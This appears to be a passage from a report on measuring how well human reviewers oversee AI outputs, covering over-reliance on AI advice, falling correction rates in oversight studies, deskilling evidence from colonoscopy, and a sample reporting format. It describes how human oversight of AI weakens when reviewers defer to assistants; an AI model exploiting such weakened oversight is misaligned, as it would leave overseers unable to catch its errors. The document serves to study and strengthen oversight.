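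The sensitivity index d′ can show whether people got better at telling good advice from bad. Here it is calculated from the share of correct advice that people accept and the share of incorrect advice that they accept, instead of the catch rate and false alarm rate. d′ is about 0.3 for the combined interface and 0.4 for the detailed one, both very low. The paper likewise concludes that the interfaces changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told correct advice from incorrect. Following it more often made sense on average, because across the experiment people overruled correct advice on 20.8% of trials and incorrect advice on only 9.7%. Even so, accepting every recommendation would have scored 75%.

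In the worked example, the same index falls from 1.03 to 0.60. The reviewers have become more accepting of advice and worse at telling which advice to accept.

### Fewer corrections on safety questions

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published the largest test of this pattern in AI oversight. They assembled 3,957 items from eight sets of questions, most of them close to real oversight work. Raters decided, for instance, whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or which of several claims about a culture were true. In all, 416 people recruited through the crowdwork platform Prolific gave 35,613 judgements. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human answer to each question.

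They tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, so that raters would not simply pick the one with the highest confidence. In the other, Gemini 3 Flash split each question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

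| Human accuracy, unaided → assisted | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got right (calculated from the published figures) | 76% → 84% | 78% → 89% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Raters corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors when they had the candidate answers. They were right on about 280 questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with about 500 for unaided raters. With the smaller questions, raters corrected about 40% fewer of Gemini's errors. These declines don't appear in the top row, which shows little difference with the candidate answers and a slight improvement with the smaller questions.

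Those lost corrections lower the best score that combining human and AI answers could achieve. Always picking the correct answer when either Sonnet or the unaided raters had it would score 78.0%. With the assisted raters, the best possible score would be about 72%. Choosing between the person and the model by their stated confidence didn't recover the loss. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, that method was 7.2 points less accurate with raters who had seen the candidate answers than with unaided raters.

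The design of the tools partly explains this. The list of alternatives was meant to help raters notice when the model's top answer was wrong, but when a different candidate on the list was correct, raters who chose from the list picked it only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on a set about which of two replies a user preferred. Gemini was meant to leave the hard parts to people, but on the cultural questions it filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing a finished answer.

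In one example, a user asked about the harmful effects of music on hormones. One reply ended with a question about whether these effects resembled what the user had seen in a film. All three unaided raters chose that reply, as the user had. Both models flagged the film question as out of place, and their mistake spread to all six assisted raters, who chose the other reply. The models' objection was reasonable given the text available to them, because the screen did not show the earlier conversation, in which the film might have come up.

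For safety, the results on the household robot are more worrying than the averages. Unaided raters judged the robot's detailed, dangerous plans correctly 89.7% of the time. Accuracy on these plans fell to 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions, while accuracy on safe plans rose. On a set about bias, both tools raised overall accuracy by more than 30 points. Because the tasks differ so much, the average is a poor guide to how a tool will affect any one of them.

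These comparisons are observational, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The raters were crowdworkers on a platform that advertised $15 for about an hour, and professional reviewers who know the subject might defer less. The researchers also counted a model as wrong if its standalone answer was wrong, even though raters sometimes saw different advice. The falls are large and nearly the same for two quite different tools, so recruitment probably doesn't explain all of them, but their exact size is uncertain.

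### Evidence, verdicts and practice

The fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind provides firmer evidence that assistance itself lowers the correction rate. Jain and colleagues divided one pool of raters into ten groups of about 72 people and gave nine of the groups different parts of the AI's output. The table shows results for three of the groups on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences.

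| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

When reviewers saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, a slightly higher overall score hid a large fall in the correction rate. Showing them only the evidence did not reduce corrections, so the researchers used it in the combined system that scored 91.3%.

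Paying raters for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance on the AI. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 67.1% of the time with this bonus, compared with 61.4% without it. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus, so their over-reliance was probably not just due to a lack of effort.

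The benefit of the evidence disappeared once the raters had more practice. By then, unaided accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%, while raters who saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, scored only 70.0%.

The combined system's score changed in the same way. It was 90.3% when practised raters had no assistance, 90.5% when they were given the evidence, and 88.9% when they were given the AI's full output. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have contributed to the earlier 91.3%, because they had opened that round to people who had already taken part.

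The raters had got better, so they had more correct judgements to lose by deferring to the assistant, which had not got worse. The people who kept coming back may also have been the more able ones from the beginning.

This is the reverse of the worked example, where the assistant improved and the reviewers declined. In both cases, the effect of assistance depends on how the reviewers' ability compares with the assistant's. An assisted score alone cannot show how either ability is changing.

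### How deferring can produce a gain

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people working with a model outscored both people working alone and the model alone. One group answered specialist exam questions, and another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Both groups could chat with a language model in one condition and worked alone in the other.

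| Correct answers | People alone | Model alone (best method) | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 57.2% | 65.6% | 75.4% |
| Story questions | 48.6% | 66.9% | 76.8% |

These results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues had hired ten, but left out two, one from each group, who had scored 84% and 89% alone and beaten the model. Leaving them out was reasonable because the study was meant to test people who knew less than the model, but Bowman and colleagues note that it made cases where the model failed to help harder to observe. They also report that participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. On the exam questions, when the group's combined answer reached the maximum possible confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

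Recchia and colleagues suggested that the exam results arose because people answered what they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before giving a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If participants had exposed the model's mistakes by questioning it, one might expect longer conversations to end in better answers.

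A rough calculation gives the score people would get by answering the questions they know and accepting the model's answer to the rest. The exam questions had four options, so an unaided score of 57.2% is what people would get if they knew 43% of the answers and guessed the others. The model, when asked each question directly, was coincidentally also right 57.2% of the time. If it was equally accurate on the questions people didn't know, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%, which is close to the participants' actual score of 75.4%.

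The close match is partly luck. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, which would lower the prediction. People can also sometimes get better answers from a model by asking in several ways, which would raise it. Still, the calculation shows that the whole gain could arise without anyone judging whether the model's argument was sound. People would correct 43% of the model's wrong answers just because they happened to know the right ones.

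For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, several points below the actual score, and the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and answer accuracy. People probably did do something more on these questions. Participants described asking the model for a quotation and then checking it against the story, which they could do because they had the text.

Gains that come from reviewers' prior knowledge, rather than from checking, are likely to shrink, because as models improve, fewer of their errors will concern things their reviewers happen to know. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know, namely law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. On their own, those figures look like a large benefit, but the model scored 75% without them,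 so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had answered wrongly in advance, and 72 of them answered it correctly, a correction rate of 37.5%. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer this time, so there was nothing to correct. Four people seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant, six had learned nothing useful, one had consulted an outside source and one already knew the answer. In the remaining 40, people had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced together the right answer from what it told them. Some people can clearly correct the model, but the raw correction rate made this look almost twice as common as it was.

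The second experiment shows another effect of deference. In it, 106 people spent about 20 minutes researching each of the model's answers online. They averaged 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received suggestions for what to research, and the model scored 75%. Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers.

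That unaided group was small and was not part of the randomised comparison, so its average is imprecise. The difference in spread is more striking, with a standard deviation of 12 points without the AI's answers and 4 to 6 points with them. Seeing the answers seems to have moved both strong and weak judges' scores towards the model's. If an organisation's reviewers all have nearly the same assisted accuracy, and it is close to the assistant's, they are probably deferring to the assistant. An organisation can check for this in its existing records.

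### Why the correction rate cannot replace an unassisted score

The correction rate isolates the items on which human judgement matters most, but there are few of these once the assistant is good. This is one reason to test reviewers without the assistant as well, since an unassisted test can use every item. At 92% accuracy, the assistant is wrong on only 80 of 1,000 reviews. If reviewers correct 8 of those, the true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere between 5% and 19%. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% with the usual standard of certainty takes about 356 items that the assistant got wrong in each period. That means roughly 4,450 reviews per period at 92% accuracy, compared with about 1,190 at 70%.

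A tester can get more data by choosing items on which the assistant is known to fail, or by planting wrong advice. But reviewers who see many bad recommendations in a short time will start to distrust the tool, so their correction rate will be higher than in ordinary work. Planted advice may also be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes.

A more serious difficulty is that the correction rate can fall when nobody's judgement has changed. At the start of the worked example, the assistant is wrong on 30 items in every 100, and reviewers correct 12 of them. Suppose its developer improves it until it is wrong on only 8, and it now gets right 11 of the 12 items that reviewers used to correct. This is plausible because developers hear about the mistakes that people notice. Reviewers would then correct only one of the 8 remaining errors, so their correction rate would drop from 40% to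 12.5% even though they are as capable as before. Their unassisted accuracy on comparable items would still be 70%, whereas in the worked example it had fallen to 55%.

The correction rate also measures what reviewers do with the tool, which may be quite different from what they could do without it. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts corrected about 45% of its errors, while unaided people judged 61.5% of the same sentences correctly. The assisted raters had not lost their ability over a few hours of rating, but they did not use it. If the unaided score had also been 45%, hiding the verdicts would not have helped, because the raters would not have known the answers anyway. Over a longer period, disuse might weaken the ability, and only an unassisted test could detect that.

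Agreement between the reviewer and the assistant is ambiguous in the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as a person starting with the right answer, receiving wrong advice and changing their mind. Someone who keeps the right answer despite that advice has relied on themselves correctly. But when the person's initial judgement matches the advice, the outcome cannot show whether they relied on it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) likewise assumes that researchers have the prediction the person made before seeing the AI's.

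Ordinary records of assisted reviews contain no such prediction. A *q*₁ of 97% could come from people who examined each item and agreed with the assistant, or from people who approved whatever it proposed. Having reviewers answer first without help would help to distinguish the two, but separate unassisted sessions better measure what people can do alone, because they are the only part of the measurement in which a better assistant cannot raise the score.

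## Interpreting a fall in unassisted accuracy

In the worked example above, unassisted accuracy fell from 70% to 55% in two years. The reviewers may have lost an ability through lack of use (deskilling). The AI's mistakes may also have become subtler, experienced reviewers may have left, or reviewers who are used to having help may not try very hard without it. Each of these calls for a different response, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which of them occurred.

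The first explanations worth ruling out are that the fall is within the test's margin of error and that reviewers raised their threshold for flagging. A higher threshold would lower the false alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

### Telling the causes apart

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs have become harder to judge | Test reviewers on unseen outputs kept back from the first round | They do as well on these as they did at the start |
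| The team has changed | Compare only people who took part in both rounds | Their scores have not fallen |
| People try less hard without the tool | In every round, offer a random half of reviewers a bonus for accuracy | The bonus raises scores by more than it used to |
| Deskilling | Retest after several weeks of work without AI | Scores stay low with a bonus but recover with practice |
| Newer reviewers never acquired the skill | Compare people trained before and after the assistant arrived | Newer people score low from their first test |

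An organisation needs to plan the check for harder outputs in advance, because reviewers may remember items they have already judged. When it first sets up its test, it should set aside a random sample of the outputs, with their reference answers, and show them to no reviewer until a later round. Otherwise, if its AI systems keep improving, it will find it very hard to tell whether its reviewers are getting worse or the remaining errors are getting harder to find.

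Changes in the team can lower its average accuracy without anyone getting worse. If every reviewer scores 70% and half are replaced by people who average 50%, the team's average falls to 60%. Following the same people avoids this problem, but the group should not include only top scorers. An unusually high score is partly luck, so it tends to be followed by a lower one even when nothing has changed (regression to the mean).

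Bonuses and practice can both improve the scores of people who have lost no skill. The unaided raters in the Google DeepMind study, for instance, got better with practice. A bonus is therefore informative only if the organisation also offered one in the first round and can compare the two gains. Similarly, reviewers whose scores have not fallen should do the same AI-free practice as those whose scores have fallen. If only the reviewers whose scores fell improve much, they are probably recovering a skill.

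Newer reviewers usually have less experience, so a fair comparison matches people at the same stage, such as six months into the job, and uses outputs of the same difficulty. Even then, a difference could reflect a change in hiring standards.

In practice, several causes will operate at once. Suppose the team originally scored 70%, and two years later it scores 55% on current outputs and 61% on the old ones kept in reserve. Suppose also that the reviewers who have been there from the start originally scored 70% and now score 65% on the old outputs. Harder outputs then account for about 6 of the 15 points lost, newcomers for about 4, and a change in the original reviewers' performance for the other 5. If a bonus raised the original reviewers' score from 70% to 72% at the start and now raises it from 65% to 70%, about 3 of those 5 points are due to reduced effort.

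That leaves 2 points for deskilling, which is far too small a change to measure. An organisation can realistically hope to identify the main cause of a large fall, but not to work out how much each cause contributed to a small one.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the most discussed evidence of deskilling. In a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

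In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the endoscopist's screen. They were taking part in a trial in which the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done in the three months or so before the software arrived with those the same endoscopists did in the three months afterwards, on days when it was off. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, to give people time to get used to the software.

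The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, working without it, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This fall of 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and for differences between endoscopists. The rate fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

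Every endoscopist worked in both periods, so newcomers can't explain the fall. The endoscopists were also too experienced for it to reflect a failure to learn the skill. The remaining possible explanations are a change in the patients, reduced effort and deskilling.

The patients matter because the detection rate depends on both the share of patients who had an adenoma and the share of those patients in whom the endoscopists found one (the catch rate). Nobody knows how many of the patients had an adenoma. If 40% did in both periods, the catch rate fell from 71% to 56%. But the published figures would be the same if the catch rate stayed at 71% and the share of patients with adenomas fell from 40% to about 32%. The trial's random allocation of days doesn't rule out the second explanation, because it makes AI days comparable with AI-free days, not the months before with the months after.

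### Criticisms and replies

In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) raises differences between the patients as a major concern. In the second period, 45.4% were men, up from 38.0%, and their median age was 59, down from 62. Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so this change should have raised the detection rate. The lower age would tend to reduce it, because the endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The researchers adjusted for whether a patient was 60 or over, but this doesn't account for differences in age within each group.

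Other differences are harder to adjust for. The reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for over a third of patients. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room to take more people from their waiting lists. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those people may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients.

Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that endoscopists may have been rushed or tired, because the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. But these figures cover diagnostic colonoscopies, which increased mainly because screening was paused, so endoscopists' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic procedures.

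Withdrawal time, which is how long an endoscopist spends examining the bowel while drawing the camera back out, would have helped to test whether endoscopists were rushing. Shorter examinations would suggest haste or lower effort, while worse results from equally long ones would be more consistent with lost skill. Zhou notes that the study doesn't report withdrawal times, and Budzyń and colleagues list this among their study's limitations.

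Critics have also objected that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a genuine loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The fall in the average was not statistically significant because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient. The average number of advanced adenomas, a more serious kind, held steady at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but endoscopists found only about 50 of these before and 40 after, so a fall of nearly half is still possible.

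With the AI, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is lower than their rate without it a few months earlier. This could be because the later patients had fewer adenomas or because the endoscopists had got worse. An earlier trial found that the same software improves detection by about 20%, so if their unassisted rate had fallen to 22.4% because they had got worse, their rate with the AI would be expected to be about 27%.

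Budzyń and colleagues thought it unlikely that the endoscopists' skills had changed over time for reasons unrelated to AI, because such experienced people would not change much in a few months. But that reasoning also counts against deskilling, especially as the endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies in the second period without AI. The researchers suggest that people who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when they used AI, and another in which physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

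A fall in unassisted accuracy could also reflect "skill reallocation", in which people practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and pay more attention to other tasks. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe this in a letter to the journal, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. An endoscopist might spend less effort watching for growths and more on making sure that the camera sees every part of the bowel. If people reviewing AI work shifted their attention in the same way, they might catch fewer coding slips without help but more design mistakes. An overall catch rate would hide this, so different kinds of flaw are worth scoring separately.

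In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and said trials were needed to establish whether the effect is real. They didn't discuss the differences between patients or the missing withdrawal times, so their answer to those criticisms is still the statistical adjustment and the list of limitations in the original paper.

The fall is large enough to take seriously, but the study can't show how much of it was due to deskilling. Testing the endoscopists on the same recorded colonoscopies before and after the software was introduced would have ruled out differences between patients as a cause. A reserved set of old AI outputs serves the same purpose when testing human reviewers of AI work.

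### Later studies of endoscopists

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,013 colonoscopies from the trial and measured how often the endoscopist found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

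| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before. For experienced endoscopists, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the Polish estimate, but not a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Three of the six got worse and three got better.

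Pedersen and colleagues think a difference in design may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If exposure to AI makes people less attentive only briefly, a fall would appear in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one. An organisation's reviewers may therefore score lower in an unassisted session in the middle of a week of assisted work than in one after a few weeks without the assistant.

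Another, simpler explanation is that the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the AI. They did no better with it than without it, and some endoscopists found its sound alerts disturbing. People are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they largely ignore, so the trial is weak evidence about what happens when a tool is good enough to depend on.

A Japanese study casts some doubt on the idea that alternating between working with and without AI does harm. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years at a centre where half of the rooms had AI. As in Poland, the same people worked both with and without it. In their unaided procedures, endoscopists who had high detection rates before the centre had AI maintained them, and the rates of those who started low did not change significantly.

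But the patients in the two kinds of room were not fully comparable. Endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. The group's *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) attributes this difference mainly to unmeasured differences between patients. Three years is also long enough for endoscopists to improve through ordinary experience, which could hide some deskilling.

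*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on deskilling only in the Polish study. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed when the Norwegian and Japanese results are included, and none of the three studies held the patients constant.

### Skills that people never acquire

A low unassisted score doesn't always mean that a skill has declined. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin of Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. They then took a quiz on what they had learned. The engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

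This is evidence of weaker learning rather than lost skill. The quiz covered what the engineers had just had the chance to learn from the task, so they can't have forgotten it through disuse. The assisted group may well have learned something from the task, but it learned less than the other group. Random assignment makes it likely that the assistant caused the difference. The trial doesn't show whether the assisted engineers would have caught up later, or whether engineers who already understood the material would lose anything by using an assistant.

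For an organisation that reviews AI work, the result is worrying because diagnosing errors is most of the job. If new reviewers learn the work with an assistant from their first day, their unassisted scores may never match their predecessors'. The team's average would then fall gradually as longer-serving staff left, even if no individual's score fell. Practice without AI might not help the newer reviewers much, because they would have no earlier ability to recover. They would probably need to be taught.

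Lenharo also reports a clearer case of lost skill. A 2018 study by Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined accountants who had used a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. People evidently can lose professional skills to automation, but more than a decade of continuous use is very different from three months of using a tool only on some days.

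### Help that works without teaching

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn from an assistant that explains its reasoning. The 67 participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they saw four news items, each a headline with a picture, and judged whether they were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items on their own. Half the items were real news and half were AI-generated.

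The chatbot was very effective while people were using it. Accuracy rose by an average of 21 points after the discussion, and people who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations.

People's unaided accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the final session than at the start of the first. If the discussions had also taught them to recognise fakes, it should have risen from one session to the next. The fall could be chance, but the margin of error runs from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point gain, so any improvement from learning was probably very small.

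Accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, too much to be chance. Nearly all of the decline was on fake news items, where accuracy fell by about 26 points, while accuracy on real ones hardly changed. The participants had apparently become worse at telling real from fake, not just more trusting, because more trusting people would also have got more of the real items right.

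Even so, the decline may not be a loss of skill. It was much larger just after people had used the chatbot than at the start of a session, and Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness contributed. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how people would have done in the third session if they had never used it. The items also changed from week to week, and the later ones may have been harder. Giving some participants the weeks' items in a different order would have addressed that, and a bonus for accuracy would have helped show whether people were still trying.

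The result is convincing evidence for a narrower claim, that repeatedly persuading people of the right answer with reasons didn't make them noticeably better at finding it themselves.

### Evidence that assistance teaches

Assistance can also come with better unaided performance. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six Polish endoscopists, three trained with AI and three without. All had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies in training. The study compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies each of them did without AI after qualifying, so all six were at the same stage of their careers.

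Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and sessile lesions, which are flatter and harder to see, in 12.5%. The others found them in 30.3% and 7.1%, respectively. The two groups' patients were very similar in age, sex and reasons for the examination. The software was the same Olympus product that Budzyń and colleagues studied.

Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training taught people to examine the bowel more carefully. Consistent with this, endoscopists trained with AI took about nine minutes to withdraw the camera, compared with about eight for the others, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients.

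The study's weakness is that each group had only three endoscopists, and they weren't randomly assigned. The published margin of error, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, was calculated as if the 6,000 colonoscopies were independent, so it doesn't account for the possibility that one group had better endoscopists. Other research has found detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees. If individuals' true rates typically differ from the average by about 5 points, two randomly chosen groups of three would differ by at least 5 points roughly one time in five. The study is a good reason to run a larger trial, but it can't establish that the AI caused the improvement.

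The results for the inexperienced endoscopists in Norway are less encouraging. Their detection rate rose while they had the AI and stayed somewhat higher after it was removed. But the three with the lowest rates before they had the AI did 25 or fewer colonoscopies each in the final phase, which raised the group's average. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between endoscopists, the lasting gain almost disappeared. Because three of the seven did so few procedures, the trial could also have missed a modest benefit.

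Okumura and colleagues suggest that their high-performing endoscopists may have learned something from the AI and applied it in unaided procedures. They concede that they can't separate this from the other effects of working both with and without AI throughout the study.

Research on calculators is somewhat reassuring. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They caution that generative AI might be different because it takes over the composition of thought, whereas a calculator takes over only arithmetic. The students were also being taught the skill that the calculator assisted with, unlike most people who use an AI assistant at work.

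How the assistant helps may matter more than whether people have one. Rani and colleagues used an AI model to classify what the chatbot did in each conversation. Asking guiding questions correlated with better unaided detection of fakes at the start of sessions (0.46), while giving away the answer at the beginning correlated with worse detection (−0.31). During the assisted part, guiding questions correlated slightly negatively with accuracy, so a chatbot that teaches well might look less helpful while people are using it.

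These correlations are only suggestive. The researchers tested many conversational strategies, so some would appear to matter by chance. The chatbot also adapted to what people said, so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have led it to ask more questions. Still, the pattern is plausible, since an alert or a question, unlike a finished answer, leaves the person something to work out.

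### How far this evidence reaches people who review AI outputs

None of these studies followed people who review AI outputs as their job. The misinformation study is probably the closest in subject, because its participants had to recognise AI-generated material. But they were paid volunteers who judged a handful of items over four weeks, and they judged whether each item was fake, not whether an AI's code or answer was correct.

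The colonoscopy studies involve professionals doing real work, but endoscopists search video for growths, while most reviewers of AI work have to understand text or code. Margondai and colleagues describe research on airline pilots that may be more relevant. Automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Reviewing AI work depends heavily on diagnosis, so AI assistance may weaken reviewers' skills more than it would a mainly visual skill.

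Reviewers of AI work may also get less unaided practice than endoscopists do. The Polish endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and the Japanese ones regularly worked in rooms that didn't have it. On a team whose assistant checks every change before a person sees it, reviewers might go for years without judging an output the assistant hasn't already checked, which would make them more like the accountants.

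A fall in the scores of human reviewers of AI work would also be harder to interpret than a fall in endoscopists' detection rates. Detection rates vary with the patients endoscopists see, but adenomas look much the same from one year to the next. Reviewers' scores would vary with the mix of work and also with the kinds of errors, which change with every new model.

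## Reporting both figures and acting on them

Readers can learn very little from an unassisted score alone, because so many things can change it. To decide what to do about a drop, they also need to know the assistant's score when working alone, the margins of error, which outputs the reviewers judged and how experienced the reviewers were, all of which fits on a page.

### A sample report

The company and every number in this example are invented. Each of 24 reviewers judged 30 code changes without the assistant and 30 different ones with it. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

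| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% (65–75) | 87% (83–91) | 84% (81–87) |
| Accuracy one year earlier | 80% (75–85) | 83% (79–87) | 74% (71–77) |
| Catch rate | 60% (53–67) | 85% (80–90) | 82% (78–86) |
| False alarm rate | 20% (15–25) | 11% (7–15) | 14% (10–17) |
| Correction rate | n/a | 33% (24–42) | n/a |
| Average time per change | 21 minutes | 12 minutes | n/a |
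| Judgements | 720 | 720 | 720 |

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outputs | 720 changes written by the company's coding model, half with a seeded error that reviewers had to name to get credit |
| Reserved outputs | 240 changes kept back from the previous year; reviewers working alone judged 78% correctly (72–84) |
| Assistant | Version 3.1, limited to five comments per change, from the same model family as the coding model; version 2.4 the year before |
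| Reviewers | A random 24 from a team of 61, with a median of six years' professional programming; 9 joined after the assistant arrived |
| Conditions | Supervised room, no time limit, no AI tools in unassisted sessions |

The reviewers' intervals are wider than the assistant's because they allow for differences between people. If the correlation between judgements by the same reviewer is 0.05, 720 judgements by 24 people give about as much information as 294 independent ones.

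The accuracies apply to a test in which half the changes were flawed. If 5% of the company's real changes are flawed, accuracy would be 79% without the assistant and 89% with it, at the same catch and false alarm rates. Readers can make this adjustment only if the company publishes both rates.

The assistant was wrong on 115 changes, and reviewers got 38 of those right. They corrected 24 of its 50 false alarms but only 14 of its 65 missed flaws. They also overruled it on 17 changes where it was right, so they added a net 21 correct verdicts out of 720, or about three percentage points.

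Unassisted accuracy fell by 10 points in a year, with a margin of error from 3 to 17, so the fall is probably real. But reviewers scored 78% on the changes reserved from the previous year, close to the 80% they scored at the time. Most of the fall therefore seems to be due to this year's changes being harder, though the reserved sample is small enough that the reviewers themselves could also have become several points less accurate.

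A test like this would take 20 hours per reviewer, or 480 hours in total, with 336 of them spent on the unassisted parts.

### Reading the four patterns

If both accuracies rise, either the reviewers have improved or the work has become easier, and the company can use the reserved outputs to find out which. Before treating the rise as good news, the company should check that nobody used AI in the unassisted sessions and that reviewers haven't learned to recognise the seeded errors.

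If both figures fall, more flaws are getting through today, which makes this the most urgent pattern. If the assistant's version hasn't changed, its own score is the first thing to check. If that score also fell, the outputs have probably become harder to review. If it held steady, the reviewers may have less time or experience than before. The company could add a second reviewer to important changes while it looks for the cause.

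In the sample report, unassisted accuracy fell while assisted accuracy rose by four points, although that rise could be due to chance. Taking the assistant away would be a mistake, because reviewers would then catch 60% of flaws instead of 85%. The sensible precautions are to find out why the unassisted score fell and to avoid relying on the assistant for kinds of work nobody has tested it on.

Assisted accuracy can also be no better than the assistant's own, however the other figures change. The reviewers' corrections and mistakes then cancel out, and the remedy depends on how often they overrule the assistant. Reviewers who overrule it twice in 720 changes are deferring to it, and might do better if they saw its verdict only after giving their own. Reviewers who overrule it 150 times and are right 75 times are using their own judgment but can't tell good advice from bad, so they need training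 more than independence. In either case the reviewers may still be useful, because they may be correcting a few serious errors and adding the same number of trivial ones. The company can check this by scoring severe flaws separately.

### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

A test measures what reviewers can do, but it doesn't show how much reviewing they do or whether that is enough. Chan and colleagues distinguish these in their account of the oversight gap, noting that a company with plenty of capacity for oversight may still skip reviews through negligence or to save money.

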